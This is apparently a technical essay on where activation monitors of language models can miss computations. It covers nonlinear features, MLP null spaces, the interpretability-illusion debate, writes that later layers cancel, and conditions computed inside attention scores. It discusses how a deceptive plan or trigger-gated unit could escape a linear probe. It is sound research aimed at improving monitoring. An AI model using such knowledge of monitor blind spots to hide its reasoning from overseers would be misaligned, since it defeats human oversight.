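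Giving the linear probe the two hidden activations instead of a and b also raises its usable information from 0 bits to 1. The total information falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because the hidden activations are the same for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). A layer can thus discard information and still make the remainder more useful to a simple probe. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between total and usable information with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but a program that processes ordinary language can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code in a neural network can likewise have high total information and low usable information.

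These definitions separate two claims that people often confuse when discussing monitoring. A property is absent from the stream if no reader, however powerful, can gain any information about it there. It is hidden from a linear monitor if linear probes have close to zero usable information about it and some richer class of readers has much more. Both claims refer to a particular layer, set of positions and range of texts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one can test whether a feature is linear only after naming the model, location, feature and dataset. They also distinguish whether a probe can recover a feature from whether the model uses it.

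A powerful probe is a problem for research on what a model has computed, because the probe may do the computation itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer linear probes. For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe does the computation. If the model stores a and b and the probe multiplies them, the alarm is just as useful as if the model had multiplied them. But a richer probe tends to need more examples, and examples of serious misconduct by a model are scarce. The error bound that Xu and colleagues derive for estimates of usable information grows with the complexity of the class of predictors and shrinks with the number of examples.

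### The trace of an internal value

A value inside a transformer block, such as a hidden activation or an attention weight, can affect the model's output only by changing the residual stream that leaves that block and every later block. At each depth, the change may appear at only one token position.

A monitor may still fail to recognise the trace, for example because it reads the stream too early. A probe in the middle of the model, like Google DeepMind's, reads the stream before the later blocks have run, so it has access to the inputs to their computations but not the results. In the XOR example, a linear probe fails below the MLP layer but may succeed above it.

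A trace can also change direction. Right after an MLP layer, the trace of a single hidden unit is consistent, because raising the unit by 1 always adds the same column of the down-projection to the stream. Later layers transform that trace in ways that depend on the rest of the text. An attention weight's trace varies from the start because it depends on the values at the positions involved. Suppose a hidden test shifts the stream along a direction d in conversations and along −d in computer code. A linear probe trained on either kind of text would work well on that kind. Across an even mixture, the score along d would have an AUC of 0.5 because the two relations cancel, as in the brain example with a modulating signal. A nonlinear probe that could also detect the kind of text would recover the test result.

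A hidden unit whose activation is zero writes nothing to the residual stream. If a unit activates only on a trigger phrase, then on text without that phrase the stream is the same as it would be if the model lacked the unit. A monitor can detect the unit's output when the phrase appears, but it cannot discover the trigger by reading the stream on ordinary text.

### Nonlinear features in language models

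The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. According to Lee and colleagues, the number of papers that use the phrase rose from 5 by the end of 2022 to 612 by the end of 2025, and a large share assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The strong form is that all features are linear, and the weak form is that some are. The weak form is hard to refute because finding a nonlinear feature does not contradict it.

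The strong form has several counterexamples. Language models place the days of the week and the months on circles, and arrange numbers in a spiral when doing addition. A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, stores a token's position in the size of its activations, much as in the earlier password example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, but finds ample evidence that linear directions approximate many features well.

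Linear probes can still answer many questions about some counterexamples, such as circular features. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, a day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). For Wednesday, at angle φ, a probe with weights (cos φ, sin φ) gives each day the score cos(θ − φ), which is highest for Wednesday. The probe therefore has an AUC of 1, and the same method works for every other day. However, a linear probe cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because a straight line can only cut a circle into two unbroken arcs.

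We have good reasons to expect most features to be linear. Each layer begins by multiplying the stream by matrices, so a feature stored along a direction is easy for the next layer to use. Models also don't need nonlinear codes to save space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold in linearly readable form may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

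The theory is less complete for the layers where monitors usually read. As Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs that training favours linear features apply only to the last layer. Yet experiments find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation. Frequency in the training data may also matter. In two models, researchers found a linear map from countries to their capitals but none from companies to their chief executives, which occur together less often. If this pattern extends to other kinds of information, rare subjects may be harder to read linearly. However, the experiment tested maps between names, not yes-or-no probes.

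Models may even make XORs linear without any need for them. Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes can often read the XOR of two features in a model, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter suggested that this is a side effect of interference. Perhaps a model represents a slightly differently when b is present, for instance because both features rely on some of the same attention heads. Any dependence of the stream vector on two values of ±1 can be written as

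x = c + a·p + b·q + ab·r

where c, p, q and r are vectors. In the XOR example r was zero. If r has any component outside the plane of p and q, a linear probe along that component ignores a and b and reads only their product. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, an exact zero would be a coincidence, so perfect linear hiding is fragile. But a small r may be lost among the other variation in the stream. Another commenter made a provisional attempt to repeat the finding and could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which is what a linear probe can achieve with no XOR direction at all.

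A readable XOR can also mislead a probe. If b is constant in the training examples, a and its XOR with b fit the labels equally well, but they disagree when b changes. Marks argued that probes should therefore fail on new kinds of text. *Compressed Computation* offers a reason they often still work. In a toy network, reading one input takes weights of up to 4, while reading the XOR takes weights of up to 13.3. The usual training methods penalise large weights, so they favour reading the single input.

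### Linear and nonlinear probes compared

Direct comparisons mostly support the linear view. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, with at most 1,024 training examples per task. Logistic regression, a linear method, had the highest AUC more often than any other kind of probe, including small neural networks and decision trees. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) covered 247 grammatical tasks and found that linear and nonlinear probes differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point on average. In *What do your logits know?*, linear probes recovered almost every attribute of a picture from the stream with near-perfect accuracy,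 even for objects that the question did not mention. The target's position in the picture was harder to recover.

When nonlinear probes outperform linear ones, the gain is usually small. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, reports an AUC of 0.734 for the best nonlinear probe of answer correctness and 0.720 for a linear probe. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* reports higher accuracy with nonlinear probes but the same pattern across layers.

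Some of these studies may have had too little data to find a nonlinear signal. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes on two datasets about students' learning. With 565 examples, the nonlinear probe was worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. With 15,384 examples, it was better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets pose different tasks, so size may not fully explain the difference, but it is in the direction we would expect from the error bound for richer readers.

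A probe with more capacity can also score higher by memorising. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its grammatical ending. Linear probes identified the ending at every depth, with accuracy near 0.9 or above in most languages. Accuracy for the dictionary form fell in deeper layers, from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, and nonlinear probes did slightly better at most depths. Li and Subramani also trained the same probes on a random label for each word. The nonlinear probes learned these labels more easily than the linear ones, so part of their advantage was memorisation.

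The fall in accuracy shows that comparing linear probes with small nonlinear ones is not enough to tell whether information is absent. In the models that the injectivity theorem covers, the deep layers still determine the word, although both probes have trouble finding it. *PoolBench* (2026) finds a similar pattern in three models. Both types of probe score near the maximum on easy concepts and near chance on hard ones, many of which are syntactic. *PoolBench* concludes that a more expressive probe would not detect the hard concepts, but the result supports this only for the nonlinear probes tested. A method that could reconstruct the text from the unpooled vectors would have the information needed to identify the syntactic concepts, because a text determines its own syntax.

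Google DeepMind's preferred probe for Gemini is nonlinear and outperforms the linear baseline. This is weak evidence that a single vector stores information nonlinearly, because the probe also combines tokens more flexibly than the baseline does.

All these comparisons cover only properties that someone thought to label, and the result can depend on the choice of label. In an early test that Lee and colleagues describe, researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed its residual stream for the state of the board. Linear probes identified whether a disc was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they identified whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent with 99% accuracy. A disc's colour follows from its owner and whose turn it is, just as ab follows from a and b. A linear monitor for colour would have performed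 poorly on this network, even though a linear probe could read each disc's owner from the stream almost perfectly.

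## MLP activity that is never written out, and writes that later layers erase

An MLP layer's hidden activations can affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection W₂, which maps many directions of activity to zero. These directions form the layer's output-null space. Activity in this space is the closest thing in a transformer to the private activity that neuroscientists found in visual cortex. The space also seems an obvious place for a computation that residual-stream monitors would miss.

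### The size of the output-null space

The MLP's down-projection, W₂, maps m hidden activations to d stream coordinates. Its outputs span at most d dimensions, so at least m − d dimensions of the hidden layer map to zero. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) calculated this minimum for GPT-2 Small in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The model's down-projection maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden layer.

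Newer models have similar proportions. In Meta's published configuration, Llama 3.1 8B has a hidden layer of 14,336 dimensions and a stream of 4,096, so the null space of each MLP layer has at least 10,240 dimensions, or 71% of the hidden layer. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes the hidden layer as typically wider than the stream in models with gated MLPs, including Qwen3 and Gemma 2. In a mixture-of-experts model, a single expert can be narrower than the stream and may then have no null space. The minimum size of the null space then depends on the combined width of all the experts that process a token.

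A null direction is usually a combination of hidden units, because a single unit is null only if its column of W₂ is zero. For example, if two units have the same column, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the update unchanged. Changes in the neurons' activity cancelled in the same way in the motor cortex example.

The null space is large, but the hidden activations depend only on the d numbers in the stream vector that enters the layer. In GPT-2 Small, they therefore lie on a curved surface of at most 768 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. Any information in the null space was already in the stream, though perhaps not in a linearly readable form. In the earlier XOR example, the stream contained a and b, but their product ab was linearly readable only in the hidden layer.

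### A name-position signal in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues found null-space activity that tracked a concept without affecting the model's answer. They gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat John's name as the person giving something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified the parts of the model that do most of this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, write to the stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found that it made no significant contribution.

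To look for the position signal, Makelov and colleagues used activation patching. In this method, researchers run the model on prompt A, save some of its activations, and insert them into a run on prompt B. If the output changes towards the answer for A, the activations appear to carry the relevant information. A researcher can also patch only one direction v, a vector of length 1. With h for the hidden activations, the patched vector is

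h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

This gives h_B the same component along v as h_A, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

They chose v by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it has the desired effect on the output. Here, the patch was meant to make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places in the first half of the sentence. The main measure was the correct name's score minus the incorrect name's score. It averages about 3.5 without a patch, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 100% reduction means the model no longer prefers either name on average.

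Any direction in the hidden layer splits into a null-space part, which W₂ maps to zero, and a perpendicular row-space part, which W₂ writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues patched the trained direction, each of its parts, and the whole hidden layer, using names and sentence templates that were not used to train the direction.

| Patched in the layer 8 MLP | Reduction in score difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
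|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |

Replacing all 3,072 activations made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but replacing the activations along just one direction removed almost half of the model's preference for that name. Replacing only the direction's null-space component could have no effect, because W₂ discards it. Yet when that component was left out, most of the direction's effect disappeared.

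The reason is that the prompts' projections onto the null-space part of v separated the two name orders much better than their projections onto the row-space part did. Most of the difference between h_A and h_B along v therefore comes from the null-space part. The patch adds that difference along all of v, including the row-space part, which W₂ writes to the stream. Activity that the model discards thus determines the size of a write that the model would not normally make. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch appears to find an existing pathway when it has created one.

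In the residual stream after layer 8, by contrast, a trained direction reduced the score difference by 140.7% and switched 74.8% of the answers. With the part that the name-copying heads ignore removed, the direction still reduced the difference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues also looked for any direction in the stream at that point that lay in the null space of every later component, and found none. They therefore recommend searching for features in the stream rather than in MLP layers.

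Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the stream. Two conditions are enough to produce one. W₂ can write to nearly any direction in the stream, so some hidden direction could produce the signal. A concept that is readable in the stream also tends to stay readable in the hidden layer, even after projection onto W₂'s null space. Neither condition requires the layer to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

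### The three-unit network

A toy network shows the arithmetic. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and returns one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output. The third carries x to the output.

Suppose the network is processing x = 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run with x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5).

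- Patching h₁ gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so nothing changes.
- Patching h₂ also changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.
- Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.
- Patching the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the two units that had no effect, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

The mixed direction therefore has the same effect as the unit that carries the signal. The difference in h₁ between the two runs pushes h₂ to a value it never takes in normal operation.

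### The reply and its aftermath

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that included the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first argued that the row-space test would rule out even the direction that carries the signal in the toy network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching the whole direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the row-space part moves it to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

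That result comes from leaving the row-space part at its reduced length of 0.45. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the row-space part to that length restores the full effect. But the rescaled test would not reject the mixed direction either. With only one output, the row space has a single direction, so both vectors have the same row-space part after rescaling. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes true carriers from illusory ones.

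Wu and colleagues also make a more general objection that does not depend on this calculation. A layer's inputs make its activity vary in many directions, and there is no reason for that variation to avoid the null space. Even a direction that faithfully represents a concept will therefore usually have a null-space part, so having one doesn't make a direction illusory.

They also questioned the experimental evidence. The trained MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they took as a failure to find any structure. The score difference can fall by half with no change in behaviour, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score difference as a measure, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three with this effect would be enough to change the answer.

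The two groups agree on the role of the MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a trained direction switched about 70% of answers in the stream after layer 8 but about 4% in the MLP's hidden activations. The figure was close to zero for the MLP's input and output vectors in every layer. Both groups also agree that directions like the one Makelov and colleagues found will be common. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Wu and colleagues disputed how often patching misleads researchers in practice.

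Newer studies compare a direction's effect with the network's own effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) takes as its reference the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. It found that the effects of DAS directions often exceed this reference because the standard training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. Training toward the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess. The MLP direction is suspect by this standard, with an effect of 46.7% against a reference of −8%. But the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also exceeds its reference, at 140.7% against 123.6%. An excess shows that the method has added something, but it doesn't show whether the direction represents the concept.

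Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that the problem extends beyond null spaces. They imagine adding to a language model a neuron that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. A trained direction could combine this inert neuron with one that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and gender would then appear to determine the verb's form. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that patching a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream could control the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Removing the subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needs it for addition.

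### Readable but inert

Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, both sides accept the algebra that matters for monitoring. If W₂n = 0, then

W₂(h + n) = W₂h

The layer writes the same update with or without n, so all later vectors and output probabilities stay the same. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) also treat changes in a matrix's null space as harmless to what the matrix computes. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov and colleagues.

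Null-space activity can therefore correlate strongly with a concept, but it cannot affect behaviour. The third premise of the blind-spot argument is that the computation is relevant to safety and affects what the model does. Null-space activity does not meet this premise, so a deceptive plan that existed only in the null space of an MLP layer could not lead to a deceptive answer.

Null-space activity might still be useful for monitoring, because a warning sign doesn't have to cause the behaviour it predicts. If the product ab shows that a model is contradicting its own knowledge, a linear probe on the hidden activations could read ab even when W₂ discards it. A nonlinear probe on the residual stream could compute the same product. The linear probe's success would not be evidence that the model uses ab.

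The activity is inert only while W₂ stays the same. A common method of editing facts adds a matrix abᵀ to W₂, so that the layer writes an extra (b · h)a. This extra term can depend on activity that the original W₂ maps to zero. In the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits with changes along a single hidden direction. When they removed the null-space part of that direction, the edits almost completely stopped working. This helps explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that does not store the fact.

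Ordinary training could have a similar effect. The gradient for W₂ is the error signal at the layer's output multiplied by hᵀ, and h includes the part in W₂'s null space. An update can therefore make the layer respond to a pattern it previously discarded, so a fine-tuned model may use activity that had no effect in the original.

### Where the brain analogy holds and where it breaks

Semedo's recordings showed that the largest fluctuations in a neural population are not necessarily the ones that predict activity in the next brain area. The same holds exactly in MLP layers. In the layer 8 MLP, the part of the trained direction that best separated the two name orders had no effect.

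The analogy does not extend to delayed effects. In Kaufman and colleagues' account of motor preparation, output-null activity does not move the muscles at first, but connections within the cortex can later turn it into a command. In the earlier example, changes of +5 and −5 in two neurons cancelled at the muscle. If the circuit then preserves the first change and removes the second, the muscle receives 5.

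Unlike the brain, an MLP layer in a standard transformer has no delayed route for its hidden activations. It computes them for one token and multiplies them by W₂, but does not pass the activations themselves to the next block or the next token. A recurrent network would be closer to the brain in this respect, because it passes its hidden state from one step to the next.

The transformer's real counterpart to motor preparation is in the residual stream. A block can write along a direction that barely affects the prediction for the current token, and a later block can turn what was written into an output. Attention can also carry this information to later tokens through the keys and values computed from the stream. A plan prepared this way may have little effect on the output at first, but it is in the vectors that monitors read. A given probe may still fail to detect it.

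### Inside a gated MLP

Gated MLPs contain values that matter but that the layer never writes out separately. SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely used gated design in modern language models, has three values for each hidden unit: the up reading u = w_up · x, the gate value s(g), where g = w_gate · x, and their product. Only the product goes through W₂. A product of 6 could come from a gate value of 2 and an up reading of 3 or the reverse, and the update would be the same. If the gate value is zero, the update does not depend on u.

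Unlike null-space activity, these values can change the output. If the gate is open, changing u changes the product and usually the update. In the earlier password example, the layer needs both readings to detect the conjunction but writes only the result.

However, g and u are weighted sums of the entries of x, the normalised stream vector that enters the layer. A linear probe on x with weights w_gate recovers g exactly, and one with weights w_up recovers u. These weights are in the model, so the probes would need no training examples. The separate readings therefore satisfy the third premise of the blind-spot argument but fail the fourth, because they are linearly readable in the stream just before the layer.

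The MLP receives the residual stream after the attention layer in the same block has added its update. A monitor that reads the stream only as it enters the block may therefore miss information that attention has just brought in, while a monitor that reads after the block gets a stream that also contains the MLP's update.

The readings can be hard to interpret. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines the weights of 12 models and finds that w_gate and w_up are close to perpendicular in most hidden units. The two can still detect the same concept, which the paper calls double checking. In two dimensions, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). A unit with these two weight vectors gives a strong positive response only when both coordinates are positive,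 which is a quarter of the plane instead of the half covered by either vector alone. One unit in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model promotes the word "well" when both of its readings indicate that "well" is likely to come next.

A gated unit can also write in two opposite directions. With a gate value of 3, an up reading of 2 adds six times the unit's column of W₂ to the stream, and an up reading of −2 subtracts the same amount. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each unit as two features, one for each sign. When g is large and positive, s(g) is close to g, and the product is approximately

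g · u = ¼ [ (u + g)² − (u − g)² ]

The product can therefore be large and positive only if u + g is large, and large and negative only if u − g is large. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate as the directions that the two features detect.

Researchers use "a unit's activation" to mean different values. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* uses the product, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate value alone. A monitor that read only the gate would give the same score whether the unit added its column to the stream or subtracted it.

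### Writes that later layers cancel

A layer can also write information to the residual stream that other layers use before a later layer cancels it. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023) measured this in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer, by following the output of one first-layer attention head. That output seems to carry information about token positions.

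Let b be the vector that the head writes and a the stream at some later point. The projection ratio

(a · b) / (b · b)

gives the amount of b in the stream. It is 1 if the whole write is present, 0 if the stream has no component along b, and negative if the stream points the other way. Across 300 prompts from the training data, the median ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when the head wrote its output, and stayed there through the second layer. It fell back to nearly 0 after the attention heads of the third layer. Six of those heads wrote in the opposite direction, and the median of their combined ratio was −0.903, so they cancelled about nine tenths of the original write.

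To test whether the six heads would have written in that direction regardless of the first head's output, Dao and colleagues subtracted that output from the vectors that the third layer's heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The cancellation largely stopped, which shows that the heads were responding to the first head's output.

Cancellation also produced misleading results from direct logit attribution, a standard interpretability method. The method applies the model's final vocabulary step to one component's output to estimate how much that component contributes to predicting a word. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head received a substantial score for "bottom", even though most of what it wrote was gone by the end of the model. The head scored about the same when it was fed an unrelated text of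 the same length.

Information may still be in the stream when the projection ratio is zero, because the model may have moved it to another direction. Its effects may also remain, since layers that used it before the cancellation have written their own updates. Later tokens can still receive the information too, because when a second-layer head processes a new token, it uses keys and values computed from the second layer's input at earlier positions, where the write is still intact.

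Evidence from larger models is less direct. Gerstner and Schütze compared the direction each hidden unit reads with the direction it writes. In all 12 models, the typical unit in the early and middle layers adds to what its up reading detects, while the typical unit in the last layers weakly opposes it. They suggest that the late units remove attributes the model doesn't need to predict the next word. But they examined weights and a few individual units, and did not follow writes from one layer to another. One unit whose weights oppose the word "again" can also reinforce it when its gate reading is slightly negative. In the older GPT-2, opposing units are instead mostly in earlier layers.

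### Choosing where to read

Erasure is the most serious of these cases for a monitor that reads only one layer. Suppose a property separates two groups of texts by three standard deviations along one direction of the residual stream. If the scores are normally distributed, a linear probe along that direction has an AUC of 0.98. If later heads cancel 90% of the difference and the other variation stays the same, the groups are only 0.3 standard deviations apart and the probe's AUC falls to 0.58. A probe trained on a layer after the cancellation might still detect the property from other traces, but one trained on a layer before it could separate the groups much more easily.

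But a probe that reads the stream earlier misses the results of later computations, so a single layer may be too late for one property and too early for another. Finding the best depth for each property requires testing probes at many layers, rather than following a general rule such as using the middle of the model. The probe for Reflection AI's Beam model, which reads the stream at several blocks, is less exposed to this problem than Google DeepMind's single-layer probe for Gemini.

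Nobody has yet shown that a large model erases safety-relevant information before its monitor reads the stream. Dao and colleagues studied a small model and a head that probably tracks position. Li and Subramani's probes became less accurate at identifying a word's dictionary form in the deeper layers of larger models, but a change in how those layers encode the word could also explain that result. A developer can check for the problem by running the same labelled examples through the model and plotting the probe's AUC layer by layer. If the AUC is high in early layers and falls before the layer the monitor reads, adding a second probe at the earlier depth would recover the signal with little extra computation, since the model computes those vectors anyway.

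## Conditions computed inside attention

An attention head's query and keys (the QK circuit) determine which positions it reads from, and its values (the OV circuit) determine what it writes. Only the OV circuit writes to the residual stream, so the reason a query matched a key stays in the attention score. That score can still change the model's behavior, whereas activity in an MLP layer's null space cannot, so a hidden computation that affects behavior is more likely to be in attention.

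### A match between two positions

Suppose a head at the current token can attend to two earlier positions, each holding a person's name. Let r be 1 if the current token is part of a password request, and 0 if not. Let s be 1 if the text identifies the person at position 1 as the account owner, and 0 if not. The head's query is the single number 2r, its key at position 1 is 2s, and its key at position 2 is 0. The score for position 1 is then 4rs, and the score for position 2 is always 0.

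| r | s | Scores | Attention weights | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 and 0 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.98 Ov₁ + 0.02 Ov₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 Ov₁ + 0.5 Ov₂ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 Ov₁ + 0.5 Ov₂ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 Ov₁ + 0.5 Ov₂ |

The head has computed the conjunction of r and s, although r is at one position and s at another. When both are present, the update differs from the other three cases by

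0.48 O(v₁ − v₂)

The direction of this difference depends only on the two values. If the head copies names, the difference points from Bob towards Anna when Anna comes first in the conversation, and the opposite way when Bob comes first.

A linear probe has to use one direction w for both conversations. Let A and B be the scores that w gives to the two names as the head writes them, and suppose each name comes first half of the time. Without the match, the update always scores (A + B)/2. With the match, it scores close to A half of the time and close to B otherwise, so it falls equally far above and below that midpoint, equally often. The AUC is therefore 0.5 for every w. A nonlinear probe could learn to distinguish one name from a blend of two, but it would have to do this for many names, in a residual stream that also holds much other information at the same position.

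A linear probe can succeed if the head copies something constant along with the name. The value at position 1 is computed from the same stream vector that holds s, so the OV circuit may also copy s. Suppose this adds a fixed vector c, multiplied by the attention weight. The update then contains 0.98c when r and s are both present, 0.5c when only s is present, and no c otherwise. A probe along c therefore ranks every case with both r and s above all other cases.

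A monitor might also detect the conjunction from its parts. If r and s are linearly readable at their own positions, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens can respond to both, and r + s is highest when both are present. This fails when the head tests whether two things agree, as in the XOR example, where every weighted sum had an AUC of 0.5. Attention is well suited to such tests because a dot product measures agreement.

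### Frozen attention patterns in circuit tracing

Researchers tracing how a model reaches an answer encountered the same gap. Anthropic's method produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly one feature influences another. The features originally came from transcoders, sparse networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. To keep the edges linear, the researchers froze the attention patterns, treating the weights from the actual run as constants. In the password example, such a graph would trace the copied name to position 1 but leave out r and s.

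For many prompts, the missing information made the graphs useless, according to Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their remedy, query-key attribution, relies on the fact that a score is linear in each of the two stream vectors. With W for the product of the head's query and key matrices, and leaving out the scaling factor,

score = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

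They trained SAEs on the residual stream and wrote both vectors in terms of the features:

xᵢ ≈ Σₘ cₘ fₘ and xⱼ ≈ Σₚ eₚ gₚ

Here f and g are feature directions, and c and e are their activations. Multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features:

score ≈ Σₘ Σₚ cₘ eₚ (fₘᵀ W gₚ)

Adding terms for the SAE's bias and its reconstruction error makes the sum exact. A researcher sorts the terms by size to see which feature at the query interacted with which feature at the key. In the password example, the list would have one entry, the pair of r and s, which contributes 4.

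The researcher also has to know which heads carried an edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed SAE features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer, and computed each head's share of the edge. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear.

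The method explains individual attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how those scores compare across positions. A head may attend to a token because that token's score is high or because the scores elsewhere are low. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the negative contributions at other positions but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

Query-key attribution starts from features of the residual stream, so when it explains an attention score well, the inputs to the condition were already in the stream and an SAE could recover them. The stream did not contain the result of comparing those inputs before the head ran.

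### Heads that copy and heads that check

Kamath and colleagues applied query-key attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the first "Sally" had influenced the answer. Query-key attribution showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the key calculations of the selected heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

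An attention score can also combine several independent tests. When a text contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The "Mary" features at the query interact with features at the key for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features at the query interact with aunt-or-uncle features at the key. The cross terms between the two tests are weak.

Rhyme is a purer example of a condition that the written content does not reveal. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that, at the word "gleam", attends to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for the "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, as it would after matching two identical words. A monitor reading this output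 could detect that a line break is likely, but not that the head had matched a rhyme.

Other heads write the result of a test in a form that later layers can use. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the colour to the banana when the two fit, while discordance heads do so when they clash. The concordance heads write a feature for plausible properties of things, the discordance heads write one for discordant statements, and these lead to features for correct and false statements. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

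To test this account, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to the banana, the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of one such head was enough to change the answer. The same heads also respond to whether a sum is correct, as in 18 + 5 = 23.

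For these heads, the fourth premise of the blind-spot argument fails. The match starts as a relation between two positions, and the heads turn it into features that a linear probe can look for at one position. These features are useful to later layers, which must produce the same answer for many different objects and colours. In the rhyme example, by contrast, copying the line break is enough to produce the right continuation, so no later layer needs a feature for "these lines rhyme". A condition is therefore most likely to leave no fixed trace when it only determines what to copy.

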